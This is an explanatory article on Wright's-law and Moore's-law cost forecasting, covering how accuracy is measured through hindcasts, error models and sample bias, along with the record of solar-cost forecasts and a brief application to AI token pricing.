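# How accurate are learning-curve and Moore's-law forecasts, and what does that mean for AI compute, usage and token prices?

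## How does a cost trend become a forecast?

To predict a technology's future cost with a learning curve or Moore's law, a forecaster estimates from past costs the steady percentage by which cost has been falling, and assumes it will keep falling by that percentage. The drop occurs each time the total quantity ever made doubles in a learning-curve forecast, and each year in a Moore's-law forecast. Engineers developed the two methods for aircraft and computer chips, and energy analysts later applied them to solar panels and batteries. Forecasters now apply the same reasoning to the computing power that goes into AI systems, how much those systems are used, and the price of using them.

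The calculation is short. Much of the difficulty is in first deciding what counts as one unit of the product and whose cost to record.

### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published his finding in 1936 in an article titled "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He had been studying how cost varies with quantity since 1922, according to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Wright found that the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far fell by a constant percentage whenever their number doubled. As a formula:

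cost = a·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production (every unit made to date), a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−w) for any x, so the percentage fall per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−w). Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log cost = log a − w·log x, so a forecaster can estimate w by fitting a line to the logarithms of the data.

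With w = 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. Aircraft makers came to regard this rate as normal, and *Learning and Experience Curves* (1981) gives 20% as the typical fall in assembly time per doubling. The description of RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* uses two names for the same curve: the "Eighty Per Cent Curve", after the share of the cost that remains after a doubling, and the "Minus One-third Curve", after the exponent. An "80% curve" in one source is therefore the same as a "20% learning rate" in another.

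Wright measured cost as a cumulative average, meaning the average over all units made so far. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives an example in which the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each and that average falls 10% with each doubling, so the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Many later writers use the cost of the latest unit instead. If the first x units cost an average of a·x^(−w) each, their total cost is a·x^(1−w), and once x is large the next unit costs about (1 − w) times the average. With w = 0.32, the next unit costs about 68% of the average and both fall 20% per doubling, so confusing the two measures puts the cost level out by about a third but doesn't change the trend.

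Wright had little data. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that his series ran to fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and 40 in the other. Wright also assumed that the manufacturer made no major changes during production. The causes he listed for falling costs included more proficient workers, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled labour do the job. Only some of these are learning, and Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

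### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast the number of components on a chip. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the package over more of them but also raises the share of chips that are defective, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put that number at 50 and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his evidence was a line through five points from 1959 to 1964.

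The same article contains a separate forecast about cost: by 1970, a component would cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965. This is closer to what forecasters now mean when they apply "Moore's law" to other technologies. The generalised form is

cost = b·e^(−mt)

where t is time in years, b is the cost at the start, and m is the rate of decline. The formula contains no production figure at all. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared this rule with Wright's on 62 technologies and argued that computing differs from other industries in its speed of improvement and not in the shape of the curve. The data in Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give an idea of the spread: transistor costs fell about 39% a year and beer costs about 3.5%.

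After estimating m, a forecaster has to choose where the forecast starts. Nagy and colleagues extend the fitted line. Solar costs had recently risen above that line, so their solar forecast drops sharply in its first year. Lafond and colleagues start from the last observed cost and multiply it by e^(−m) for each year ahead. The two forecasts have the same slope but can predict quite different costs.

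### Converting between rates

The same rate of cost decline can be expressed in several ways. The log rate, m, is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost. The annual factor, e^(−m), is each year's cost divided by the previous year's, and one minus that factor is the yearly percentage fall. The half-life, the time cost takes to halve, is (ln 2)/m, or about 0.693/m years, so m is 0.693 divided by the half-life. For a quantity growing at log rate g, the annual factor is e^g and the doubling time is 0.693/g years.

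The solar row below uses the rate that Lafond and colleagues estimated from 41 years of inflation-adjusted data. The last row is hypothetical.

| Decline | Log rate per year | Annual factor | Fall per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.89 | 11% | 5.7 years |
| Moore's cost forecast for 1965–1970 | 0.461 | 0.63 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| Ten times cheaper every year | 2.303 | 0.10 | 90% | 3.6 months |

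The log rate and the percentage are nearly equal at slow rates but differ widely at fast ones, so they are not interchangeable. Annualising a short record is also risky. A price that halves in three months is falling at a rate of 94% a year, but that annual figure includes a forecast for the nine months outside the record.

### Why the two rules often agree

Wright's law makes cost depend on production and Moore's makes it depend on the calendar. In 1979 D. Sahal, writing on what he called progress functions, pointed out that the two can describe the same path. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x₀·e^(gt). Put this into Wright's formula:

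cost = a·(x₀·e^(gt))^(−w) = a·x₀^(−w)·e^(−wgt)

The first part, a·x₀^(−w), is a constant and plays the role of b. What remains is Moore's formula with m = w·g.

If w = 0.32 and cumulative production grows 30% a year, the log rate of growth is ln 1.3, or 0.262, so m = 0.32 × 0.262 = 0.084 and cost falls about 8% a year. Using 0.30 instead of 0.262 would wrongly give about 9%, because the formula requires a log rate rather than a percentage.

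Lafond and colleagues measured w, g and m separately for 51 products, which allows a check. Five of them appear here without their minus signs, with the product w·g worked out from the other columns:

| Product | w | g | w·g | m as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Solar modules | 0.380 | 0.318 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Laser diodes | 0.270 | 0.824 | 0.222 | 0.293 |
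| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 0.357 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Milk | 2.591 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.020 |

The match is close for transistors and solar modules. It is looser for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production growth varied much more from year to year. The estimate of w gives the most weight to the fastest-growing years, so it can differ from the simple ratio of averages. A learning rate quoted alone can also mislead. For milk, where the series tracks a performance measure instead of cost, w implies a learning rate of 83%, far above that of transistors, yet milk improved by only 2% a year because cumulative production hardly grew.

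Cumulative production often grows smoothly, partly because a running total smooths out yearly fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. If annual production grows about 30% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only a little over a third as much as the growth rate of annual production. It is therefore not very surprising that Wright's law performed only slightly better than Moore's law in tests by Nagy and colleagues.

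Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If w stays at 0.32 but growth in cumulative production slows from 30% a year to 10%, the forecast cost after ten years is 74% of its starting level under Wright's law. It is 43% under Moore's law, which still assumes the old 8% annual decline. Forecasting cost for a given date with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production up to that date, which Moore's law doesn't need.

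The choice matters most to someone deciding whether to subsidise or invest. If making more of a product lowers its cost, buying more of it early makes the cost fall sooner. A smooth historical record is not enough to establish that higher production lowered the cost. Costs may have fallen over time for other reasons, and lower prices may have increased sales, so that falling costs partly caused the growth in production.

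### A producer's cost and a buyer's price

Both formulas describe cost, but the data are often prices. The B-17 bomber shows how differently the two can change. Mishina reports that the average direct labour per airframe delivered by Boeing's Seattle plant fell 89%, from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the government paid per airplane fell only 40%, from $242,200 for the first of the production version to $144,824 for the last. Materials made up more of the cost than labour did, and the airplane improved in the meantime. A learning rate fitted to the hours (28% per doubling, on the simplest regression) would have overstated the fall in price.

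The hours rose toward the end, reaching 21,357 in December 1944, when Boeing was cutting back B-17 output to make room for the B-29. Wright's formula cannot produce a rise while cumulative production is still growing, as it was then. The increase suggests that the pace of production mattered as well as the running total.

Profit margins can also make prices a misleading measure of costs. A seller that charges $1 for something that costs 50 cents to make can halve its price without any technical progress, but halving it again would mean selling at a loss unless its costs fell. A forecaster who treats the first cut as a trend will expect more like it. A seller can also keep its price steady while its costs fall, so the price record doesn't show the progress. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that using prices biases the estimates whenever prices and costs change at different rates, as they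 typically do when firms set prices with future learning in mind.

### The units of AI

Language models process text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and providers bill usage by the token. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and inference volume is the number of tokens processed in a given period. To apply Wright's law to tokens, a forecaster would need the running total of inference volume, whereas Moore's law requires only prices and their dates.

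Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Multiplying it by the cost per operation gives the spending on computation. If training compute grew fourfold in a year while the cost per operation fell 30%, spending would grow 2.8-fold.

The list price is the price a provider posts, before discounts. It is usually set per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text a user sends) and output (the text the model produces). At hypothetical rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.1 cents. Some large customers negotiate discounts, and a record of list prices won't show changes in those discounts.

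### Two indexes, one market

New language models replace old ones and differ from them in quality, so a price trend for "a token" depends on how the statistician handles the turnover. A matched-model index tracks the same products from one period to the next and averages their price changes. A hedonic index regresses price on measured quality to estimate how much prices changed with quality held constant.

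They can differ even with only three models, as an invented example shows. In the first year, model A scores 50 on a benchmark and costs $1 per million tokens, while model B scores 70 and costs $4. In the second year, A still costs $1, B is no longer sold, and a new model, C, scores 70 and costs $2.

Only A was on sale in both years, and its price did not change, so the matched-model index is flat. The hedonic index comes from regressing the logarithm of price on the benchmark score and a marker for the second year. The scores on offer are 50 and 70 in both years, so average quality is unchanged and the marker's coefficient equals the change in the average log price. The geometric mean price fell 29%, from $2 to $1.41. The price of the cheapest model scoring 70 fell by half.

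The hedonic figure accounts for C's arrival, which the matched-model figure misses entirely, but it is only as good as the quality score. Suppose a different benchmark gives A and B the same scores as before and gives C a 60. Price then doubles with every ten points in both years, so C's price is exactly what the earlier relationship between price and score would predict, and the hedonic index shows no fall either.

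## How is the accuracy of a trend forecast measured?

Researchers mostly test forecasting rules for cost trends with hindcasts, because publishing forecasts and waiting for the results can take decades. In a hindcast, they apply the rule to data up to some past date and compare its predictions with what happened next.

### A hindcast step by step

Suppose there are 20 yearly cost figures for some product, which cost $100 in year 0 and $60 in year 5. To test Moore's law on it, a researcher would:

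1. Choose a past date, here year 5, and ignore everything after it.
2. Fit the rule to the earlier data. The logarithm of cost fell by ln(100/60) = 0.511 in five years, or 0.102 a year.
3. Make a forecast. For year 8, three years ahead, the rule gives 60·e^(−0.102×3), or about $44.
4. Compute the log error. If the product really cost $50 in year 8, the error is ln(50/44.2) = 0.12, meaning that it cost 13% more than forecast.
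5. Repeat for every other horizon (the number of years ahead), then move the date forward a year and start again.

With a window of five yearly changes, the 20 figures give 105 forecasts, of which 14 are for one year ahead and one is for 14 years ahead. There is therefore always the least evidence about accuracy at the longest range.

Logarithms are useful for measuring forecast error because percentages treat high and low forecasts differently. If the outcome is $100, a forecast of $200 is 100% too high and a forecast of $50 is 50% too low, though both are wrong by a factor of two. In natural logarithms, both errors are 0.693 in size.

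### Bias, spread, calibration and a naive rival

The average of the log errors gives the bias. If each error is the log outcome minus the log forecast, a positive average means costs fell more slowly than the rule predicted. A rule with no bias can still be inaccurate, because the errors of a forecast that is double the outcome and one that is half the outcome average to zero. The spread, usually the root mean square of the errors, measures how far off a typical forecast is in either direction.

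Calibration applies to distributional forecasts, which give probabilities for a range of outcomes. If a forecaster publishes many 90% ranges, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them. A more thorough check is to record the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome landed. Outcomes should land in each tenth of the distribution about equally often. Too many outcomes at both ends mean the ranges were too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they were too wide.

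Errors may also be small only because the cost hardly changed. The usual remedy is to compare the forecast with a naive one on the same data, such as a prediction that next year's cost will equal this year's. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, with a baseline called ARIMA, a standard statistical model that projects a series from its own past. Despite their extra complexity, S-curves mostly did only about as well as ARIMA, and for a minority of emerging technologies their average percentage error was about a hundred times larger. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a percentage error has no upper limit when a forecast is too high but cannot exceed 100% when it is too low.

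### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large comparison of rules for forecasting technology costs. They used every data series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data. For each past date, they fitted each rule to all the earlier data.

| Rule | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
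| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall, by a small margin |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | The date | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Removed because of large, erratic errors |

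The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Cumulative production tends to rise over time, so many different combinations of production and time fit past data about equally well but then give different forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) write in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that overfitting is still common in forecasts of renewable energy costs, and that many earlier forecasts were wrong.

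Wright's law was more accurate than Moore's law by a small margin, at the boundary of statistical significance. The hindcasts favored Wright's law by using actual production, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. But the data contained too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth, where Wright's law should do better if production drives cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer still regard the choice between the two laws as open.

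Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### How fast the error grew

The study's headline figure, growth in error of 2.5% a year, is easy to misread. Nagy and colleagues took the absolute log error, in base 10, and then its square root, because the root grew in a roughly straight line with the horizon:

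root error = a + b × (years ahead)

Across the five remaining rules, a lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. The 2.5% refers to b. Squaring the root error and raising 10 to the result converts it back to a factor. With a and b at the middle of their ranges, the root error at ten years is 0.175 + 10 × 0.026 = 0.435. Its square is 0.189, and 10^0.189 is 1.55, so a typical ten-year forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.55.

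| Horizon | Root error | Factor at the middle of the ranges | Factor at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.28–0.33 | 1.24 | 1.20–1.29 |
| 10 years | 0.40–0.47 | 1.55 | 1.45–1.66 |
| 20 years | 0.64–0.75 | 3.0 | 2.6–3.7 |

The last column pairs the lowest a with the lowest b and the highest a with the highest b, so its range is slightly wider than the true spread between the rules. Compounding 2.5% a year for 20 years gives an expected error of 64%, but the typical forecast was off by a factor of three. These factors come from squaring an average square root, which gives less than the average error, so they describe a typical miss and somewhat underweight the worst ones.

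The formula gives an error of 6% to 9% even at a horizon of zero, because these forecasts extend the fitted line instead of starting from the latest cost.

### Costs as a random walk

These results give the average size of past errors, but not the error to expect for a particular technology with, say, 12 years of data and uneven progress. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for that expected error and tested it on 53 technologies.

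They assumed that the logarithm of cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, the steady yearly change (negative when cost is falling), and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, the expected cost in every later year is also 20% higher. A fitted trend line would treat the rise as temporary.

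The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years from the latest cost. The log error then has two parts:

error = τ(μ − estimated μ) + (the sum of the next τ shocks)

The variance of an average of m independent changes is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake in μ by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so the first part contributes K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks contribute K² each, or K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add:

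error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from unpredictable shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend from a short record. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. Beyond that point, error in the estimated slope dominates, and the standard error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

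The table applies the formula to a technology with K = 0.10, which is fairly typical of the chemicals in the dataset. Each entry is one standard error, expressed as a factor. The last column also accounts for autocorrelation, explained below.

| Horizon | m = 5 | m = 15 | m = 30 | m = 15, with autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 10 years | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
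| 20 years | 2.72 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 2.51 |

The formula also shows when a trend forecast should beat the naive forecast of no change. The naive forecast ignores the drift, so its mean squared error is μ²τ² + K²τ. Both forecasts share the shock term K²τ, so the trend forecast has the smaller error if K²/m is less than μ². That means m must exceed (K/μ)², whatever the horizon. On Lafond and colleagues' estimates, one yearly change is enough for transistors (μ = −0.498, K = 0.240), but primary aluminium (μ = −0.022, K = 0.080) needs about 14. With fewer, a forecaster would do better to assume no change.

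Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly log rate of improvement. A technology that improves at a log rate of 0.10 would have a K near 0.10, and one that improves at 0.50 would have a K near 0.40. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance, but suggested that it might reflect a trade-off between risk and return in technological investment, among other possible explanations.

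### Why the scaled errors follow a Student distribution

An error of 0.3 is large for beer but small for computer memory. Dividing each error by K√(τ + τ²/m) puts them on one scale. If the forecaster knew K, the scaled errors would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, whatever the technology or horizon. A researcher can then pool thousands of errors from series that are each too short to test alone.

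In practice the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes. Sometimes those years are unusually calm, so the estimate is too low and dividing an ordinary error by it gives a very large result. The ratio follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, because it is a standard normal variable divided by an independent estimate of its spread. This distribution has fatter tails than the normal, especially when m is small.

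With m = 5, a 95% range extends 2.78 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. For an estimated K of 0.10 and a ten-year horizon, the range widens from a factor of 2.9 either way to a factor of 4.6. With m = 3, the variance of the scaled error is infinite, so Farmer and Lafond could not use a window shorter than four changes.

### What the test found

For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes, to get as many forecasts as possible. That gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size.

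The authors put the excess down to autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. In their extended model the yearly shock is v(t) + θ·v(t−1), where v is a fresh disturbance and θ is the share that recurs a year later. Each disturbance eventually moves the cost by (1 + θ)v. The yearly changes, from which the forecaster estimates K, show a variance of only (1 + θ²) times that of v. Over long horizons and with plenty of data, the error variance is therefore larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

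(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

The exact version replaces τ + τ²/m with A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

With θ = 0.63, the long-run factor is 1.9, and the predicted errors match the observed ones at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. The distribution of the scaled errors was also close to the Student curve. To test the fit, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole dataset 10,000 times and ran the same hindcast on each simulation. Between 16% and 21% of the simulations were further from the curve than the real data, depending on the measure of distance, so the model passed. With θ = 0.25, about 1% or fewer were further away, so the model failed, and it failed even more clearly with no autocorrelation.

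Farmer and Lafond chose a θ of 0.63 because it made the simulated errors as large as the real ones. When they estimated θ from each series and averaged the results, they got about 0.25. Even that may partly reflect how costs are recorded, since many yearly costs are averages over the year, and averaging a pure random walk in this way produces a θ of about 0.27 by itself. The larger value probably also reflects things the model leaves out, such as trends that change speed. It seems safer to treat 0.63 as an empirical allowance for extra error than as a measurement of how long shocks last. Farmer and Lafond say they could not establish whether the model is correctly specified.

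Forecasts based on longer windows of past data had smaller errors. The errors shrank at about the rate expected if each technology's trend were constant, so discarding old data did not help. The test found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though the evidence for this is limited.

### Error ranges for experience curves

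Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law. They kept 51 of the 53 products, dropping DNA sequencing because it had no production data and electric ranges because their production had not grown. They related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production, X. Without autocorrelation, the error variance becomes

σ²(τ + (sum of future X)²/(sum of past X²))

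where σ is the yearly variation in cost that production doesn't explain. If cumulative production always grows at the same rate, the second term reduces to τ²/m and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. If growth speeds up, the forecast gets less certain. Take ten past changes at a constant rate and a ten-year horizon. The two terms are then 10 and 10, but if future growth is twice as fast as past growth they are 10 and 40, and the standard error rises by 58%. Uneven growth in the past has the opposite effect, because it gives the regression more to work with.

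Knowing production helped very little. For transistors, the unexplained yearly variation was 0.226 with production in the model and 0.240 without it. For hard disks, it was higher with production (0.364) than without it (0.314). Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's in the hindcasts, and when one made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction. A 2008 study by S. Alberth instead found experience curves far better than a time trend. Lafond and colleagues note that their dataset and statistical method differed from Alberth's, and that their result is closer to that of the 62-technology contest.

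The predicted error ranges held reasonably well. At horizons up to 20 years, the average squared errors and the distribution of outcomes across forecast percentiles were both compatible with the ranges from simulated data. The simulations used an autocorrelation of 0.19, the average over the individual products after the authors removed nine extreme estimates. Choosing the autocorrelation to match the forecast errors, as the earlier study did, suggested a value nearer 0.4. That value changed with the window and the maximum horizon, which the authors took as a sign that the model is not quite right.

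This check pools all the products, so ranges that were too wide for some could have offset ranges that were too narrow for others. The authors also used the true future production, so the ranges leave out a large source of uncertainty. Someone using Wright's law to forecast the cost in a given year would have to estimate production too, and would need a wider range.

### Which technologies got into the data

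All three studies draw largely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. The database contains what earlier researchers had published, often as examples of experience curves. Lafond and colleagues warn that this probably creates "a strong sample bias". A product that disappeared after six years could not meet the ten-year minimum for the 62-technology contest, and researchers were unlikely to publish an experience curve for a product whose cost did not fall.

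Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn, motor gasoline and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen at a log rate of 0.13 a year. Removing them was reasonable because the study was about improving technologies. But the test for improvement used the complete record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then stalled could have looked excellent at the time and still been removed. The slight bias toward optimism at long horizons is therefore probably an underestimate.

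The filter also favours the trend forecast over the no-change forecast. A technology passed if its drift was large compared with K divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes, and the trend forecast beats the no-change forecast under nearly the same condition. So most of the technologies that passed were ones where extrapolation should work.

The mix is also narrow. By the authors' labels, 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series end before the oil shocks of the 1970s, which would have been a hard test of forecasts for products made from oil.

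The units in the data are often inconsistent, which Farmer and Lafond argue makes forecasts look worse than they would with better data. For example, the database counted each television as one set, even though televisions improved greatly. None of the studies measures whether this outweighs the effect of selection, which makes forecasts look better.

### Thousands of forecasts, few independent ones

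A forecast from 1980 to 1990 and another from 1981 to 1991 share nine years of the same shocks, so if one is too low, the other probably is too. The comparison of forecasting rules produced 37,745 errors from only 62 histories, and treating those errors as independent would make almost any difference look significant. Nagy and colleagues accounted for this by including the correlation between neighbouring errors in their statistical model. The other two studies account for it with simulated datasets, in which the forecasts overlap exactly as the real ones do. However, the simulations generate each technology's series separately, so they don't reproduce shocks that hit many products at once, such as a jump in energy prices.

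Long series also contribute far more forecasts than short ones. Based on the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, milk alone, with 79 years of data, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts. Only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for a 20-year forecast, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with equal weight for each technology and again with random halves of the dataset, and the pattern of error growth held both times. But neither check adds 20-year histories, so the evidence at that horizon is much weaker than a reader might expect from the total of 8,212 forecasts.

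### A hindcast and a published forecast

A hindcast is designed by someone who knows how things turned out, however carefully they ignore the later data. That knowledge can affect the choice of technology, unit and statistical method, as well as the numbers used. For example, Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much of each product had been made before its records began. They based their estimates on production growth over the entire record, including years after the supposed forecast date, which no forecaster at the time could have done. The effect may well be small.

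Forecasters who published their predictions had to commit to a technology, a unit and a date before knowing the outcome. If a forecast depended on production, they had to predict that too, and any error in that prediction counts against the forecast. But published forecasts provide less data. A hindcast can yield 105 errors from one 20-year series, while a published forecast yields one for each date it names, often with no probability range to check. Published forecasts also have their own selection problem, since people are more likely to remember and cite those that were strikingly right or wrong.

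## How accurate were cost forecasts for energy technologies?

Most published forecasts of solar costs were far too high. Researchers who model climate policy overestimated the 2020 cost of a solar power system about fourfold on average. Forecasters who extended the long-run trend also underestimated how fast costs would fall, though their errors grew more slowly. Forecasts of nuclear power costs were usually too low, and for decades US forecasts were about a third of the eventual cost.

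### Solar costs in energy models

Integrated assessment models simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together, and researchers use them to look for the cheapest way of meeting a climate target. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams with the actual costs of solar power systems. The average projected fall in costs from 2010 to 2020 was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year.

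A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate of decline, and $54 if costs had fallen 6% a year. At the actual rate, it cost $20. The average projection was therefore 3.9 times the actual cost, and even the most optimistic was at least 2.7 times the actual cost.

The figure of 2,905 overstates the strength of the evidence. Each team ran its model many times under different policies but kept most of its assumptions about solar the same. The number of independent opinions is probably closer to nine, though all nine teams erred in the same direction.

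Weak policy assumptions don't easily explain why projected costs fell so slowly. Modellers can reasonably say that their runs are projections of what would happen under a given policy, not forecasts, and that under a weak policy the world builds little solar and learns little from it. But with the 23% learning rate that Lafond and colleagues estimated for solar modules, a cost fall of 2.6% a year corresponds to cumulative production growing only 7% a year, and a fall of 6% to growth of 18%. According to Way and colleagues, the energy supplied by solar panels had grown 44% a year on average for 30 years. They also found that projected electricity costs were well above actual costs even in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. Some of the teams reported their projections in 2014 or later, although the projections start in 2010, so part of the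 fall they missed had already happened.

Many of these models include Wright's law. If solar gets cheaper, the model builds more of it, which makes it cheaper again. To stop this loop from producing implausibly fast construction, modellers limit how quickly solar can grow and set a floor on its cost. Way and colleagues collected floor costs that modellers had reported between 1997 and 2020, and found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They knew of no empirical evidence for any floor. Both kinds of limit lead the models to project less solar at a higher price.

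The trend methods did better in the same comparison. Way and colleagues cite a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, based on Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any projection made at the time with these models or by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. But this is a single forecast, and they selected it after the 2020 costs were known. They also ran hindcasts of Wright's law, and most of the later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The hindcasts were less accurate for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water and have a short, erratic cost record. Like Lafond and colleagues, they used actual deployment in these hindcasts.

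### Forecasts of how much solar would be built

Deployment has been no easier to forecast than cost. In 2009 the IEA expected the world's solar capacity to grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030, an average increase of 10.5 gigawatts a year. Capacity instead grew by about 32 gigawatts a year and passed 244 in 2016. That was annual growth of about 40%, compared with the 12% the IEA expected.

Simple extrapolation of growth has instead been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its historical rate. They contrasted this with an IEA scenario, meant to be favourable to renewables, in which solar panels generated 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is a minority of the energy people use, so the extrapolated figure for 2027 will be much too high.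 The IEA's figure looks too low, since solar seems likely to reach 16% of electricity well before 2050, but it can't be checked for some time.

Farmer and Lafond offered the 20% as a simple trend calculation, without the error ranges they gave for costs, and said they hoped to develop similar methods for production. Cost can keep falling by a steady percentage for a very long time because it never reaches zero, but a steady percentage rise in market share has to slow down before the share reaches 100%.

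### The solar-module forecasts, checked against 2025 and 2026

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules (the panels alone, without installation) is now old enough to check. It starts from $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and falls at a log rate of 0.10 a year, the average over 33 yearly changes. The median forecast for 2025, 12 years ahead, is 0.82·e^(−0.10×12), or $0.25 in 2013 dollars. Their volatility of 0.15 and autocorrelation of 0.63 give a standard error of 0.82 in log terms at that horizon, so the 95% range runs from $0.05 to $1.23.

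The most convenient measure of actual module prices is a weekly benchmark from OPIS, a price-reporting company. It gives the price of TOPCon modules, now the mainstream type, at a Chinese port before shipping and import duties. pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide* (2025) reported a benchmark of $0.088 per watt, and its *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026) reported $0.108. The table converts these prices to 2013 dollars, assuming general US inflation of about 35% from 2013 to 2025 and about 40% from 2013 to 2026.

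| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 2013 dollars | $0.25 | $0.22 |
| 95% range, 2013 dollars | $0.05–$1.23 | $0.04–$1.21 |
| Actual price as quoted | $0.088 | $0.108 |
| Actual price, 2013 dollars | $0.065 | $0.077 |
| Median forecast divided by actual | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Where the actual price fell in the forecast distribution | 5th percentile | 11th percentile |

So the forecast was too high by a factor of three to four, and the price landed inside the range but near its lower end. Up to November 2025 the price fell at a log rate of about 0.21 a year, twice the forecast rate. The probable range for the 2025 price, 5 cents to $1.23, was so wide that the price was likely to land inside it. It would have been little help to someone deciding in 2013 whether to build a module factory.

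Lafond and colleagues estimated a somewhat steeper fall, 0.121 a year in log terms. Applied to the same 2013 price, their rate gives $0.19 for 2025, still about three times the actual price. Their published forecast starts from a later price, so this tests only their rate. Their formula gives a range of $0.05 to $0.71, which includes the actual price. The range is narrower because they assumed less autocorrelation.

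Their forecast also assumed that cumulative production would keep growing at a log rate of 0.32, or about 37% a year, which they acknowledged was faster than most of the literature expected. Even faster growth cannot explain the miss. With their learning rate, the actual fall in price would have required cumulative production to grow about 74% a year, or nearly 800-fold between 2013 and 2025. The world made far fewer modules than that, so the price must have fallen by more with each doubling of cumulative production than it had in the past.

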